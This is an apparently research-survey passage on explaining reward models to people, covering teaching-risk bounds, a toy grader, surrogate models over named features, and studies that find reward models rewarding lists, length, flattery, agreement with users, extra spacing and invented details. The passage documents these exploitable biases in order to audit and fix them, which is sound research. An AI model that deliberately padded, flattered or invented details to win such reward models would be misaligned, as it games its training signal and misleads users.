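A high teaching risk doesn't always lead to poor performance. In simulated grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random views of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners did well even when it was fairly high. They call their bound overly conservative. Risk mattered less when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, because a learner could then do well by knowing a single good location, even a distant one.

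Haug and colleagues propose teaching the learner features as well as giving demonstrations. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeatedly adds the feature from a fixed list that most reduces the teaching risk. In 100 random grids with 70 features on the list, learners did better with its choices than with randomly chosen features. A rival method that simulated the learner's progress with every candidate feature did slightly better, but it took much longer and required knowledge of how the learner learns. The list has to be limited, because otherwise the teacher could offer the true reward as a feature and reduce the risk to zero in one step. For human learners, Haug and colleagues suggest allowing only simple combinations of things people can observe.

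### A grader with an unlisted feature

Suppose the toy grader also gives 0.5 for bullet points, on top of 0.8 for correctness, 0.5 for length and 0.2 for flattery. Neither the selector nor the reader has thought of bullet points. In the third teaching pair, a correct response beats a wrong one that is longer and more flattering:

0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1

If the wrong response also happens to have bullet points and the correct one does not, the result reverses:

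0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4

The reader sees the wrong response win and wrongly concludes that length and flattery together outweigh correctness. The other two pairs don't contradict this. Weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 fit all three examples, and they are the weights of one of the wrong graders that the teaching set was supposed to rule out. When neither response has bullet points, the reader will expect the longer, more flattering wrong answer to beat the correct one.

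The other two teaching pairs have leads of 0.2 and 0.3, so bullet points in the losing response would reverse them as well. If all three pairs reverse, the reader infers that correctness, length and flattery all count against a response. The three false constraints are consistent with one another, so the reader can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Every other lead in the original grader is a sum of these three, so the reader will get all 13 comparisons wrong. Even if each response has a 50 percent chance of containing bullet points, regardless of its other properties, the chance that at least one of the three pairs reverses is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 percent.

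Teaching sets are especially vulnerable to this problem because the close comparisons that are most informative about the listed weights are also the easiest for an unlisted feature to reverse. The closest comparison always belongs to the set, since the smallest lead cannot be a sum of other leads. In the toy grader, bullet points in the losing response would reverse four of the 13 comparisons, including all three teaching pairs. They would tie two others and leave seven unchanged.

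A reader who saw the third pair both with and without bullet points could discover the problem, because the winner would change. But the selector has no feature for bullet points, so it treats the two versions as the same comparison, and nothing leads it to show both.

The squared weights of the four-feature grader add up to 1.18, so its weight vector has a norm of 1.086. A reader who knows every feature except bullet points has a teaching risk of 0.5/1.086, or about 0.46. If the reader also overlooks length, the risk rises to about 0.65. Overlooking only flattery would give a risk of 0.18, because flattery has a small weight.

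These numbers depend on the units. Suppose the grader counted up to ten bullet points and gave 0.05 for each. Ten bullet points would still be worth 0.5, but the risk from overlooking them would fall to about 0.05. The bound still accounts for their influence, because D grows with the feature's range, but ρ alone is meaningful only if the features have comparable scales. Computing ρ also requires the true weights of all the features, including those the reader lacks, and nobody has such a list for named properties of text.

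### What real reward models respond to

The toy grader's bullet points have a counterpart in real reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, they took 100 prompts and had a language model rewrite a response to each one to show more of that property. The language model then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions had the marks of rewriting. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged which response was better.

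The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five properties, they disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50 percent for jargon and vagueness but was about 15 percent for lists, because people usually liked the lists too. A preference that people share can still mislead a reader who hasn't thought of it, although readers may be more likely to think of a shared preference.

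Some of these preferences may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models and found that when only one of the two responses had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but the direction also differs, since on average people slightly disfavored responses with these properties while the models favored them.

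The study could find only the properties its designers had chosen in advance. Fein and colleagues found that reward correlates with a property few people would think to list, which is how typical a response is of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they calculated how predictable 4,800 responses were to that model compared with a panel of others. The average strength of the correlation with reward was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of individual language models. By the researchers' rough measure, correlations of that size account for 4 to 16 percent of the variation in reward rankings. Naming this property would not help a reader much, because people have no obvious way to judge how typical a text is of Qwen or Llama.

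### Properties that one direction cannot capture

A name is useful in a linear model only if the property behaves like a single feature. Fein and colleagues tested something close to this by trying to remove properties from reward models. They averaged the hidden states of responses with a property, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

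h′ = h − (p · h)p

Because the last layer is linear, this is the same as changing its weights:

w · h′ = [w − (w · p)p] · h

If p captures the property fully, then w · p acts as the weight on it, and removing p should remove the preference.

The correction worked fairly well for length. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored the short correct answers above wrong ones 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. With padding, the figure rose to 83.7 percent. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, a newer reward model, padding lowered it from 81.2 to 56.2 percent. After the correction, the figures for padded answers were 46.6 and 75.5 percent respectively, much closer to those for short answers. Corrections for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list also helped,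 though position effects remained in several models. Applying several corrections together reduced average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the right option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five reward models sided with the user in 23.7 to 63.3 percent of cases. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction reduced this rate from 50.0 to 36.2 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 percent on math problems. The correction also removed useful agreement. On MMLU questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the rate at which it followed a correct suggestion fell from 82.6 to 37.2 percent. A user's suggestion can be good evidence about the answer, and no single direction separated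 that evidence from flattery.

Liu and colleagues had more success with edits to the last layer. They prepared a separate edit for each of several properties and chose which ones to apply to each dataset. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. They also used one edited reward model to select responses and to train language models, and the results were less flattering, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that linear edits can reduce flattery, even if they cannot isolate it. It is consistent with the findings of Fein and colleagues, because a reward model can favor less flattering responses overall and still fail to distinguish a user's good suggestions from bad ones.

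A property that no single direction captures remains a problem for a person reading examples, even after someone names it. The reader can add "agrees with the user" to the list of features, but no single weight describes how it affects the reward model's score.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The weights of the last layer are the same for every prompt, but the effective weight of a named property can vary. Adding the property to a response x changes the score by

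w · [h(q, x with the property) − h(q, x without it)]

The difference in brackets depends on the prompt q, so the same change in wording can raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, even though w stays fixed.

Fein and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested hedging. They compared two versions of wrong answers, a direct version beginning "The answer is" and a hedged version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table shows how often the hedged version scored higher for three of their reward models. PlausibleQA contains factual questions with believable wrong answers, and BigBench is a mixture of tasks.

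| Reward model | Math problems | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

The two versions always differ by the same words. If each property of the wording had one fixed weight, the same version would always score higher, and every figure in the table would be 0 or 100 percent. The figures for Skywork-Llama-8B are fairly close to this, but those for AllenAI-Llama-8B are not. Someone who concluded from math problems that AllenAI-Llama-8B penalizes hedging would correctly predict which version scores higher on 94.4 percent of the math pairs but only 37.4 percent of the PlausibleQA pairs, which is worse than guessing.

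The effect of hedging also depends on whether the reward model ranks the answers to the question correctly. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 84.6 percent of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 23.5 percent of the time where it ranked them wrongly. A reader who sees only the prompt and the two versions of the answer cannot tell which kind of question it is.

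Fein and colleagues designed the test to measure a bias, so it doesn't show which aspect of a prompt changes the weight. The four datasets differ in subject, difficulty and the kinds of wrong answers they contain. Liu and colleagues also argue that the properties that matter vary between datasets, so they choose edits separately for each one. But one of the two measures they use to choose them is how strongly a property and the reward vary together. This measure can change just because responses in one dataset differ more in length, for example, even if the weight on length stays the same.

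The robot-teaching methods cannot represent a weight that changes from prompt to prompt. Even HSCOT uses one set of weights for all environments, which is reasonable for a car with a single reward function. With text, a reader who sees pairs from only one kind of prompt may learn a rule that fails on others. If the pairs come from several kinds of prompt, the constraints on a weight may conflict, with some requiring it to be positive and others negative.

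Giving each kind of prompt its own weights makes the reward linear again, but it multiplies the number of examples needed. Four features and ten kinds of prompt make 40 weights, so a teaching set needs at least 40 pairs if the pool spans them all. The reader must also know how to sort prompts into these kinds. Teaching the reward model's behavior on one kind of prompt, and claiming nothing about the others, takes fewer examples, but a single weight may still describe that behavior poorly. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, the best fixed rule about hedged wrong answers would be that hedging wins, but that rule would be wrong on 37.4 percent of pairs.

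## Drawing up a list of features for text

A reward model doesn't supply features that readers recognize, but a simpler model, called a surrogate, can imitate its choices using named properties such as specificity or repetition. An algorithm such as SCOT can work with the surrogate's weights, and the reader gets a short list of things to look for. A teaching set can also be much smaller with 14 features than with thousands of coordinates.

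The drawback is that the reader learns about the surrogate, and only indirectly about the reward model. If the two choose the same response in 70 percent of pairs, a reader who has learned the surrogate perfectly will predict the reward model correctly 70 percent of the time. How well the reader can predict the reward model therefore depends heavily on which features are on the list.

### Fitting the weights

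Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, fitted a linear model over named features. They wanted to replace ordinary reward models rather than explain one, but the procedure is the same. For each feature, they wrote a prompt that asks a language model to give a response a number. They used GPT-3.5 for this in one version and the smaller Flan-T5-XL in another. They then rescaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and used logistic regression to find the weights λ that best predict the winner of each pair:

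P(A beats B) = σ(λ₁[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] + … + λₖ[sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)])

Here s₁(A) is response A's score on the first feature. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. Suppose specificity has a weight of 0.6 and repetition a weight of −0.4. If A is one standard deviation more specific than B and one standard deviation more repetitive, A's reward is 0.2 higher and A has a 55 percent chance of being preferred.

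If annotators label the pairs, the model learns people's preferences. To get a surrogate for a reward model, we instead label the text with the higher reward as the winner of each pair. These labels are easy to get because we can run the reward model as often as we like. Scoring the features takes more computation. With a separate prompt for each score, scoring 13 features for both texts in 10,000 pairs takes 260,000 language model prompts.

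### Names written in advance

The simplest method is to write the list by hand. Go and colleagues used 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, relevance, specificity, bias and repetition, and added length as a fourteenth. Feature names can also come from scoring rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer.

A written list of features can be easy to read but explain little. One of the 13 features is helpfulness, which is close to an overall rating of the response. If a surrogate gives helpfulness most of the weight, it may predict well, but the reader learns only that the reward model prefers helpful responses. This is a milder form of the earlier problem, in which the reward itself was the only feature.

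A list also needs evidence that its features affected the choices. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divide preferences into five dimensions with five sub-features each. The sub-features of style, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. They give GPT-4o two responses, tell it which one people preferred, and have it infer the likely reason in each dimension. It has to pick exactly one sub-feature per dimension, so it will give a stylistic reason even when style had nothing to do with the choice. Plausible guesses may be good enough for keeping a language model's training data varied, which is how Kim and colleagues use them, but they are not good enough for explaining a reward model.

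### Names discovered in data

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used a program to write the list in *Dataset Featurization*. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 responses that people had preferred with five others and proposed five features that set it apart. The program grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group, and dropped any feature present in fewer than 5 percent of the responses. It then built the final list greedily, at each step adding the feature that most helped another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the text of the responses.

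They did this for two sets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and SHP. Language models wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, and people wrote those in SHP. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model used these ratings to predict which response people preferred. The table shows the linear model's accuracy on test pairs.

| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
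| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The 14 expert-written features come from Go and colleagues. On HH-RLHF, even 50 discovered features did slightly worse than these 14. On SHP, 14 discovered features did about as well as the expert-written ones, and 50 did better. Automatic discovery saves the work of writing a list, but these results don't show that it produces a better one.

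Some of the 50 features would be easy to teach. On HH-RLHF, the largest weight was 0.283, for "includes educational content", and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had a weight of 0.206. But "focuses on human behavior and nationality", at −0.122, gives a reader little idea of what to look for. On SHP, the largest weight was 0.217, for "conveys surprise or unexpectedness".

The program chose features that help to predict the text, but these may not affect anyone's preferences. A bigger problem for explaining a reward model is that the program can miss a small detail that strongly affects the score, because that detail may do almost nothing to predict the rest of the text. The program also looked only at preferred responses, so it would miss a property that appears only in rejected ones.

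Developers can also take features from inside a model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a network to split a language model's hidden state into tens of thousands of features. They had GPT-4o name the features from texts that activated them, and fitted a reward as a weighted sum of the features. This produces a new reward model rather than a surrogate for an existing one. With their settings, up to 192 features can contribute to one score in the 8-billion-parameter version.

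### Names tested on the reward model

Neither a written list of features nor one discovered in the text depends on what the reward model does. Another approach is to propose a behavior, edit responses to add or remove it, and see whether the model's score changes.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses this approach to search for preferences that people would not want. A language model looks at several responses to a prompt and their rewards, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model rewrites responses so that each attribute is present in one version and absent in the other. The strength of the reward model's preference for an attribute is the average difference in reward between the two versions over many prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compares the versions, as a stand-in for human judgment. The program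 keeps the attributes that raise the reward most and that Claude favors least, has a language model propose variations on them, and repeats the process.

A search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, covered 20 topics. Seventeen candidate biases, from seven of the topics, passed the filters. On new prompts, ten of these had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on both the reward model and Claude.

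The strangest candidate was "Triple spaces between words", on questions about the assistant's political opinions. Few people would have listed spacing in advance. One of the sampled responses contained a typo, so the program first proposed spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the reward by 0.76, and extra spacing between words, which raised it by 0.91, although Claude preferred the spaced version only 22 percent of the time. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, and Claude preferred them 3 percent of the time.

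Such a search may name a feature too narrowly. On questions about invented events, one candidate was a short quotation attributed to a named official, with no source. A reader told to look for invented quotations would miss invented dates and places. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. Claude preferred them only 16 percent of the time.

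This search can't supply a complete list of features for a surrogate, because it discards everything that Claude also likes. Correctness may affect the reward more than spacing does, but the search would omit it.

### How RewardExplainer learns to explain

*RewardExplainer* looks for good and bad reasons alike. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read a response pair and list the behaviors that made one response score higher. The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and a smaller model with 4 to 12 billion parameters learns to imitate them. These explanations may sound plausible and still be wrong, so the second stage tests the smaller model's own proposals on the reward model:

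1. The explainer proposes behaviors for a new pair, drawing four sets of proposals to get some variety.
2. A language model checks that each behavior is clearly present in the winning response and weaker or absent in the losing one.
3. It adds the behavior to the losing response and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited responses. A behavior passes if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
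5. The explainer trains on comparisons between behaviors that passed and behaviors that did not, which makes it more likely to propose the kind that pass.

One example uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The losing response is muddled and mentions that cattle have wings. The winning response begins by saying that cattle cannot fly. The proposed behavior is answering the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the losing response raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Moving the direct answer to the end of the winning response lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750, so the behavior passed both checks. But the added sentence also makes the muddled response more accurate, so directness may not account for the whole increase.

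The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. They compared it with GPT-4o and with an older method that picks attributes from a fixed list. The ranges in the table cover the three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three sizes of explainer.

| Source of explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Passed both | Judge picked the winner |
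|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attribute list | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| *RewardExplainer*, first stage only | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| *RewardExplainer*, both stages | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The fully trained explainer passed both checks about twice as often as the fixed list. Its advantage over GPT-4o was smaller, between 3 and 13 percentage points, which means much of the improvement over the fixed list comes from letting a language model make proposals freely. More than half of the explainer's proposals still failed at least one check.

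### What the 82 to 92 percent measures

The results in the last column come from a language model judge, so they don't directly show whether explanations help people predict the reward model. The judge received a response pair and one explanation, and had to say which response would score higher if the explanation were the only criterion. Its answer counted as correct if it matched the reward model's choice.

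The judge saw the same pair that the explainer had described, and the explainer knew which response had won. An accuracy of 82 to 92 percent therefore shows that the explanations usually describe a real difference between the two responses and get its direction right. It doesn't show that they predict the reward model's choices on other pairs. For example, if only the winning response has a numbered list, the explanation "uses a numbered list" lets the judge pick the winner even if the numbering had no effect on the score.

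The two editing checks are better evidence because they involve the reward model, but they also use the original pair and count any change in the expected direction, however small. If an edit only moves the score up or down at random, it has a 50 percent chance of passing each check and, if the two checks are independent, a 25 percent chance of passing both. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of a general preference. The method of Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it averages the effect of each attribute over many prompts and tests the remaining attributes on new ones.

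A retraining experiment gives some evidence that the explanations hold beyond single pairs. The researchers took six unwanted behaviors that the explainer had found in RM-Mistral-7B and added them to losing responses. They then retrained the reward model on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons. Its accuracy on a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2 percent, so the targeted pairs contributed about 2.5 points. The corresponding gain for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B was only 0.4 points.

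The researchers also merged explanations from 100 pairs into a list of 15 general preferences for RM-Mistral-7B. One entry is that the model favors plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. Another is that it favors answers that go beyond the question and add background. Both may be true, but when one response is plain and the other adds background, the list doesn't show which one the model will prefer. The researchers did not fit a surrogate, which would have given each entry a weight and shown which preference is stronger, at least on average.

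### Agreement with the reward model

The basic test of a surrogate is how often it picks the same winner as the reward model on pairs not used to fit it. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The accuracies of 62 to 69 percent in the study by Bravansky and colleagues are for human choices, so they are weak evidence of agreement with a reward model. Suppose a surrogate matches people on 68 percent of pairs and a reward model matches them on 75 percent. The two could agree with each other on anywhere from 43 percent of pairs, if they never make the same mistake, to 93 percent, if the surrogate is right only where the reward model is also right.

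Go and colleagues came closer to the test we need. They used existing reward models based on DeBERTa to choose the winners, then fitted their 14-feature model to those choices. They also trained an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters on the same labels. Then they generated up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, picked the response that each imitation scored highest, and checked how the original scored it. Picking the highest score tends to find responses that the imitation overrates. The gap between the two scores grew with the number of responses, but it was smaller for the 14-feature model. A short list of named features can therefore imitate a reward model better than a large network does, at least when the labels are limited. But the gap between scores can't be converted into a percentage of agreement, and the responses came from Flan-T5-Large, a small language model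 by today's standards.

A surrogate should also be tested on pairs from sources other than its training source. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B had no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one when users asked for instructions for everyday tasks. A surrogate fitted to the mixture would give lists a weight near zero and then fail on requests for instructions. Testing on the mixture would not reveal this failure if such requests were rare, because overall agreement could still be high.

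Average agreement can also be misleading about the pairs that matter most for teaching. Suppose the surrogate's lead differs from the reward model's by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When the surrogate gives one response a lead of 3, its winner is almost certainly right. When the lead is 0.1, its winner is wrong 46 percent of the time. The teaching methods tend to pick close pairs, where the surrogate is least reliable. The reward model should therefore always determine the winner in the examples that readers see, and anyone testing a surrogate should measure its agreement on close pairs separately.

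### Weights that cannot be trusted

Readers learn from a surrogate's weights as well as its predictions, but different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose that in every pair used for fitting, the longer response is also more detailed by the same amount. Any weights on length and detail that sum to 0.5 may then fit equally well. The weights could be 0.5 on length and 0 on detail, or the reverse. They could also be 3 on length and −2.5 on detail, which would suggest that the reward model penalizes detail.

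In practice, features usually overlap only partly. In ordinary linear regression, if two features have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is

1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be if they were unrelated. A correlation of 0.9 makes the margin of error 2.3 times as wide, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7 times as wide. The list used by Go and colleagues includes both "readability" and "easy-to-understand", and it has specificity, enough detail, being too long, and length itself. They add a penalty that keeps only the most important features, but when two features are almost the same, the choice between them may be close to arbitrary.

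Overlapping features cause particular trouble for teaching. The toy grader's teaching set included a comparison of length against flattery. If length and detail nearly always go together in the data, few pairs offer a similar comparison between a longer response and a more detailed one. The surrogates with weights of 0.5 and 0 disagree on exactly those pairs, so a selector would choose them, but the fit provides almost no evidence about which response should win.

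One way to check the weights is to fit the surrogate twice, on separate halves of the data, and compare the results. Go and colleagues did a similar check on scores and found that two models fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons gave more similar scores than two ordinary reward models did, even on responses chosen because one model in the pair scored them highly. The order of the weights was also mostly the same whether GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL had scored the features. Bravansky and colleagues found that the most stable model on SHP had only 5 features, though the one with 50 was more accurate. They suspect that the longer lists let the model fit noise.

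### What 90 percent agreement can hide

An auditor usually wants to find the preference that nobody expected, and overall agreement is a poor guide to whether the surrogate has captured it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the reward model on 1,800 of 2,000 test pairs. In 20 of the pairs, or 1 percent, one response has an odd property that is missing from the surrogate's feature list, and the reward model always prefers that response. The surrogate will get about half of these pairs right by chance, so the missing property accounts for only about 10 of the 200 disagreements. Adding it to the list would raise agreement from 90 to 90.5 percent, and anyone who judged features by how much they improve agreement might leave it out. The 5 percent threshold in dataset featurization would have removed it before the fitting began.

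A missed preference matters because a property that is rare in the test pairs may become common once a language model learns to maximize the reward, as the word "goblin" did at OpenAI.

Even perfect agreement would not rule out such a preference, because the test pairs may not contain the property. Ordinary responses rarely have three spaces between words, and Wang and colleagues found this preference only because their search created responses that did.

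When the property does occur, the disagreements are the best place to look for it. In the example, it appears in 1 percent of all pairs but 5 percent of the disagreements. An auditor could start with the disagreements in which the reward model favored its choice by the largest margin. *RewardExplainer* similarly searches for unwanted behaviors by keeping only explanations from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. An auditor could apply the same explainer to pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the surrogate, and add the behaviors that pass to the list. The researchers did not test this use.

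### Whether a short list is enough

The best argument for a short list is that each additional feature tends to improve accuracy less. On HH-RLHF, 5 discovered features raised accuracy from the 50 percent of random guessing to 63.6 percent, and another 45 raised it only to 68.1. The first 5 provided 75 percent of the total gain there and 66 percent on SHP. These figures measure how well the features predict people's choices, which are inconsistent, and that limits the accuracy of any list. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so a surrogate could predict its choices better than these figures suggest. The imitation of the DeBERTa models with 14 features also supports this.

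But some of what a short list misses is systematic. Explanations from a fixed list passed both editing checks only half as often as RewardExplainer's, which suggests that many of the behaviors affecting the score were not on the list or were too specific for its terms. Adding features to the list would not capture the flattery and hedging effects that Fein and colleagues found, because a surrogate with one weight per feature can't represent them.

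The accuracies for human choices don't show which of these positions is right, and neither does the judge's 82 to 92 percent. To find out, someone would have to fit a surrogate to a modern reward model's choices and test it on new pairs, topic by topic. Until someone does this for a particular reward model, a short list is most defensible for a single topic, such as requests for instructions, where the weights are less likely to change from prompt to prompt. A surrogate that agreed with the reward model on 90 percent of new pairs on that topic would be worth teaching as an account of its main preferences. Finding its rare preferences would still require a separate search, using responses edited to contain things that ordinary responses do not.

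## Finding candidate examples among possible texts

A surrogate supplies the features and weights for the selector to teach. The selector also needs candidate examples to choose from, but nobody can list every possible text.

### Counting scenes and counting texts

Huang and colleagues built their 21,216 highway scenes by combining six settings. The simulated car has one of two goals, merging right or driving on. Another car starts in one of three lanes, at one of 16 distances and one of 13 speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes to one of four speeds over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 possibilities. This gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 scenes. The researchers knew the simulated car's reward and how it moves, so they could compute its best drive in any of them.

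Text has no comparable list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most of these are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each token would leave 10¹⁰⁰ texts.

One-token responses are an exception because there are few enough to score them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. At 10,000 answers per second, scoring 128,000 one-token answers would take 13 seconds. With the same vocabulary, scoring every two-token answer would take 19 days, and every three-token answer about 6,600 years.

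Even these rankings were complete for only one prompt. The reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, and a negatively worded prompt reversed this. Christian and colleagues also used an optimization method to look for longer texts with extreme scores, but such a search can't rule out a higher-scoring text.

Nobody can compute the best response to a prompt, so examples for text have to be comparisons rather than demonstrations. This limits each example to one constraint, whereas a demonstration can supply many.

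### A guarantee that covers only the pool

SCOT can cover every constraint on a grid because it starts from a complete list. With text, it has to start from a sampled pool of response pairs, so its guarantee applies only to that pool.

Brown and Niekum's sampling for continuous spaces has the same limit. They point out that SCOT still always finishes, because the same sample supplies both the constraints and the demonstrations that cover them. SCOT would therefore reach full coverage even with a pool of five pairs, so full coverage is no evidence that the sample was large enough.

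Suppose the toy grader's pool lacks the teaching pair in which a correct response beats one that is both longer and more flattering, but has the other 12 comparisons. SCOT again chooses three pairs: flattery alone, length against flattery, and correctness against length. These determine the winners of all 12 comparisons. But a wrong grader with weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.5 for length and 0.2 for flattery also fits all 12, and it picks the wrong winner in the missing comparison.

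New pairs are a better test. For each one, a linear program can check whether the chosen examples already determine the winner. If they often don't, the pool was too small.

### What 300 pairs can rule out

Suppose a behavior occurs in a share p of response pairs. The chance that 300 randomly drawn pairs all lack it is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the behavior occurs in 1 percent of such pairs, the probability that none of 300 pairs shows it is 4.9 percent. So if we find no cases in 300 pairs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the behavior occurs in fewer than about 1 percent of such pairs. For n pairs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 pairs.

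The limit applies to one behavior chosen in advance. If an auditor looks for 20 behaviors and finds none of them, the limit that covers all 20 at once is about 2 percent. The auditor must also be able to recognize each behavior, which is easy for bullet points but harder for extra spaces between words. The limit also holds only for pairs from the same source, so a limit based on ordinary chats doesn't apply to the responses a language model writes after training against the reward model.

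We can use the same arithmetic to check a teaching set. If the chosen examples determine the winner in all of 300 fresh pairs, we can be 95 percent confident that they fail to do so in fewer than about 1 percent of such pairs.

A larger pool helps mainly with features already on the list. If a behavior occurs in one pair in 10,000, a pool of 300 pairs has a 97 percent chance of containing no examples of it, while a pool of a million would contain about 100. The reward model can score a million pairs, but without a feature for the behavior, the selector has no basis for picking out those 100.

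### Logged pairs and clusters

The easiest pool to build is a set of existing responses, such as those in chat logs or in comparisons that annotators have labeled. These are realistic, but their properties tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts also have more typos. If a reward model gives the negative texts lower scores on average, the cause may be the negativity, the typos or both. A reader can't tell which from the average scores or from studying pairs in the dataset.

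A logged pool may also contain many pairs that teach nearly the same thing. Grouping them by meaning and choosing from every group would make the examples more varied. In the closest precedent, the driving study, Huang and colleagues sorted the scenes into merging, braking, tailgating and everything else. Most scenes were in the last group, where the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other car, so a random sample contains mostly uninformative scenes.

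Each group had two strategies, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it, which made eight clusters. One version of the selector first chose drives as usual, until no further drive would noticeably raise the probability of the true weights. It then added the drives from unused clusters that were most informative according to the learner model.

The driving clusters depend on the car's behavior, which reflects its reward. Clusters of texts based on meaning would correspond less closely to what the reward model does. For example, they would put two pairs of texts about bread recipes together, even if one pair sets accuracy against length and the other sets flattery against formatting.

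It may be more useful to cluster the prompts, since a property's effect can vary with the kind of prompt. If a topic makes up 0.5 percent of the pool, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 22 percent chance of missing it, but a selector that draws from every cluster will include the topic if it has its own cluster. Clustering can't supply comparisons that the pool lacks.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

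Rewriting can supply missing comparisons. Someone changes one property of a response and pairs the result with the original. The two responses are called a minimal pair because they are meant to differ only in that property.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines controlled rewrites with a procedure for choosing which comparison to show. Of the existing methods for text, this one is the closest to robot teaching. It uses 15 attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the response involves private information) and verbosity. To make this list, the researchers had GPT-4o suggest reasons for the reward models' choices, merged similar suggestions and compared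 them with lists from earlier work.

The method starts from a response pair that the reward model has scored. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the response around those words, making the winner worse or the loser better on that attribute. This produces 30 rewrites, 15 of each response.

The reward model then compares each rewrite with the other original response. A rewrite is a counterfactual if the preference flips and a semifactual if it stays the same. In one example, the prompt was a request for advice about a school exam. A vaguer version of the winning response scored lower than the original but still beat the losing response, so it was a semifactual. A version that encouraged cheating lost, so it was a counterfactual.

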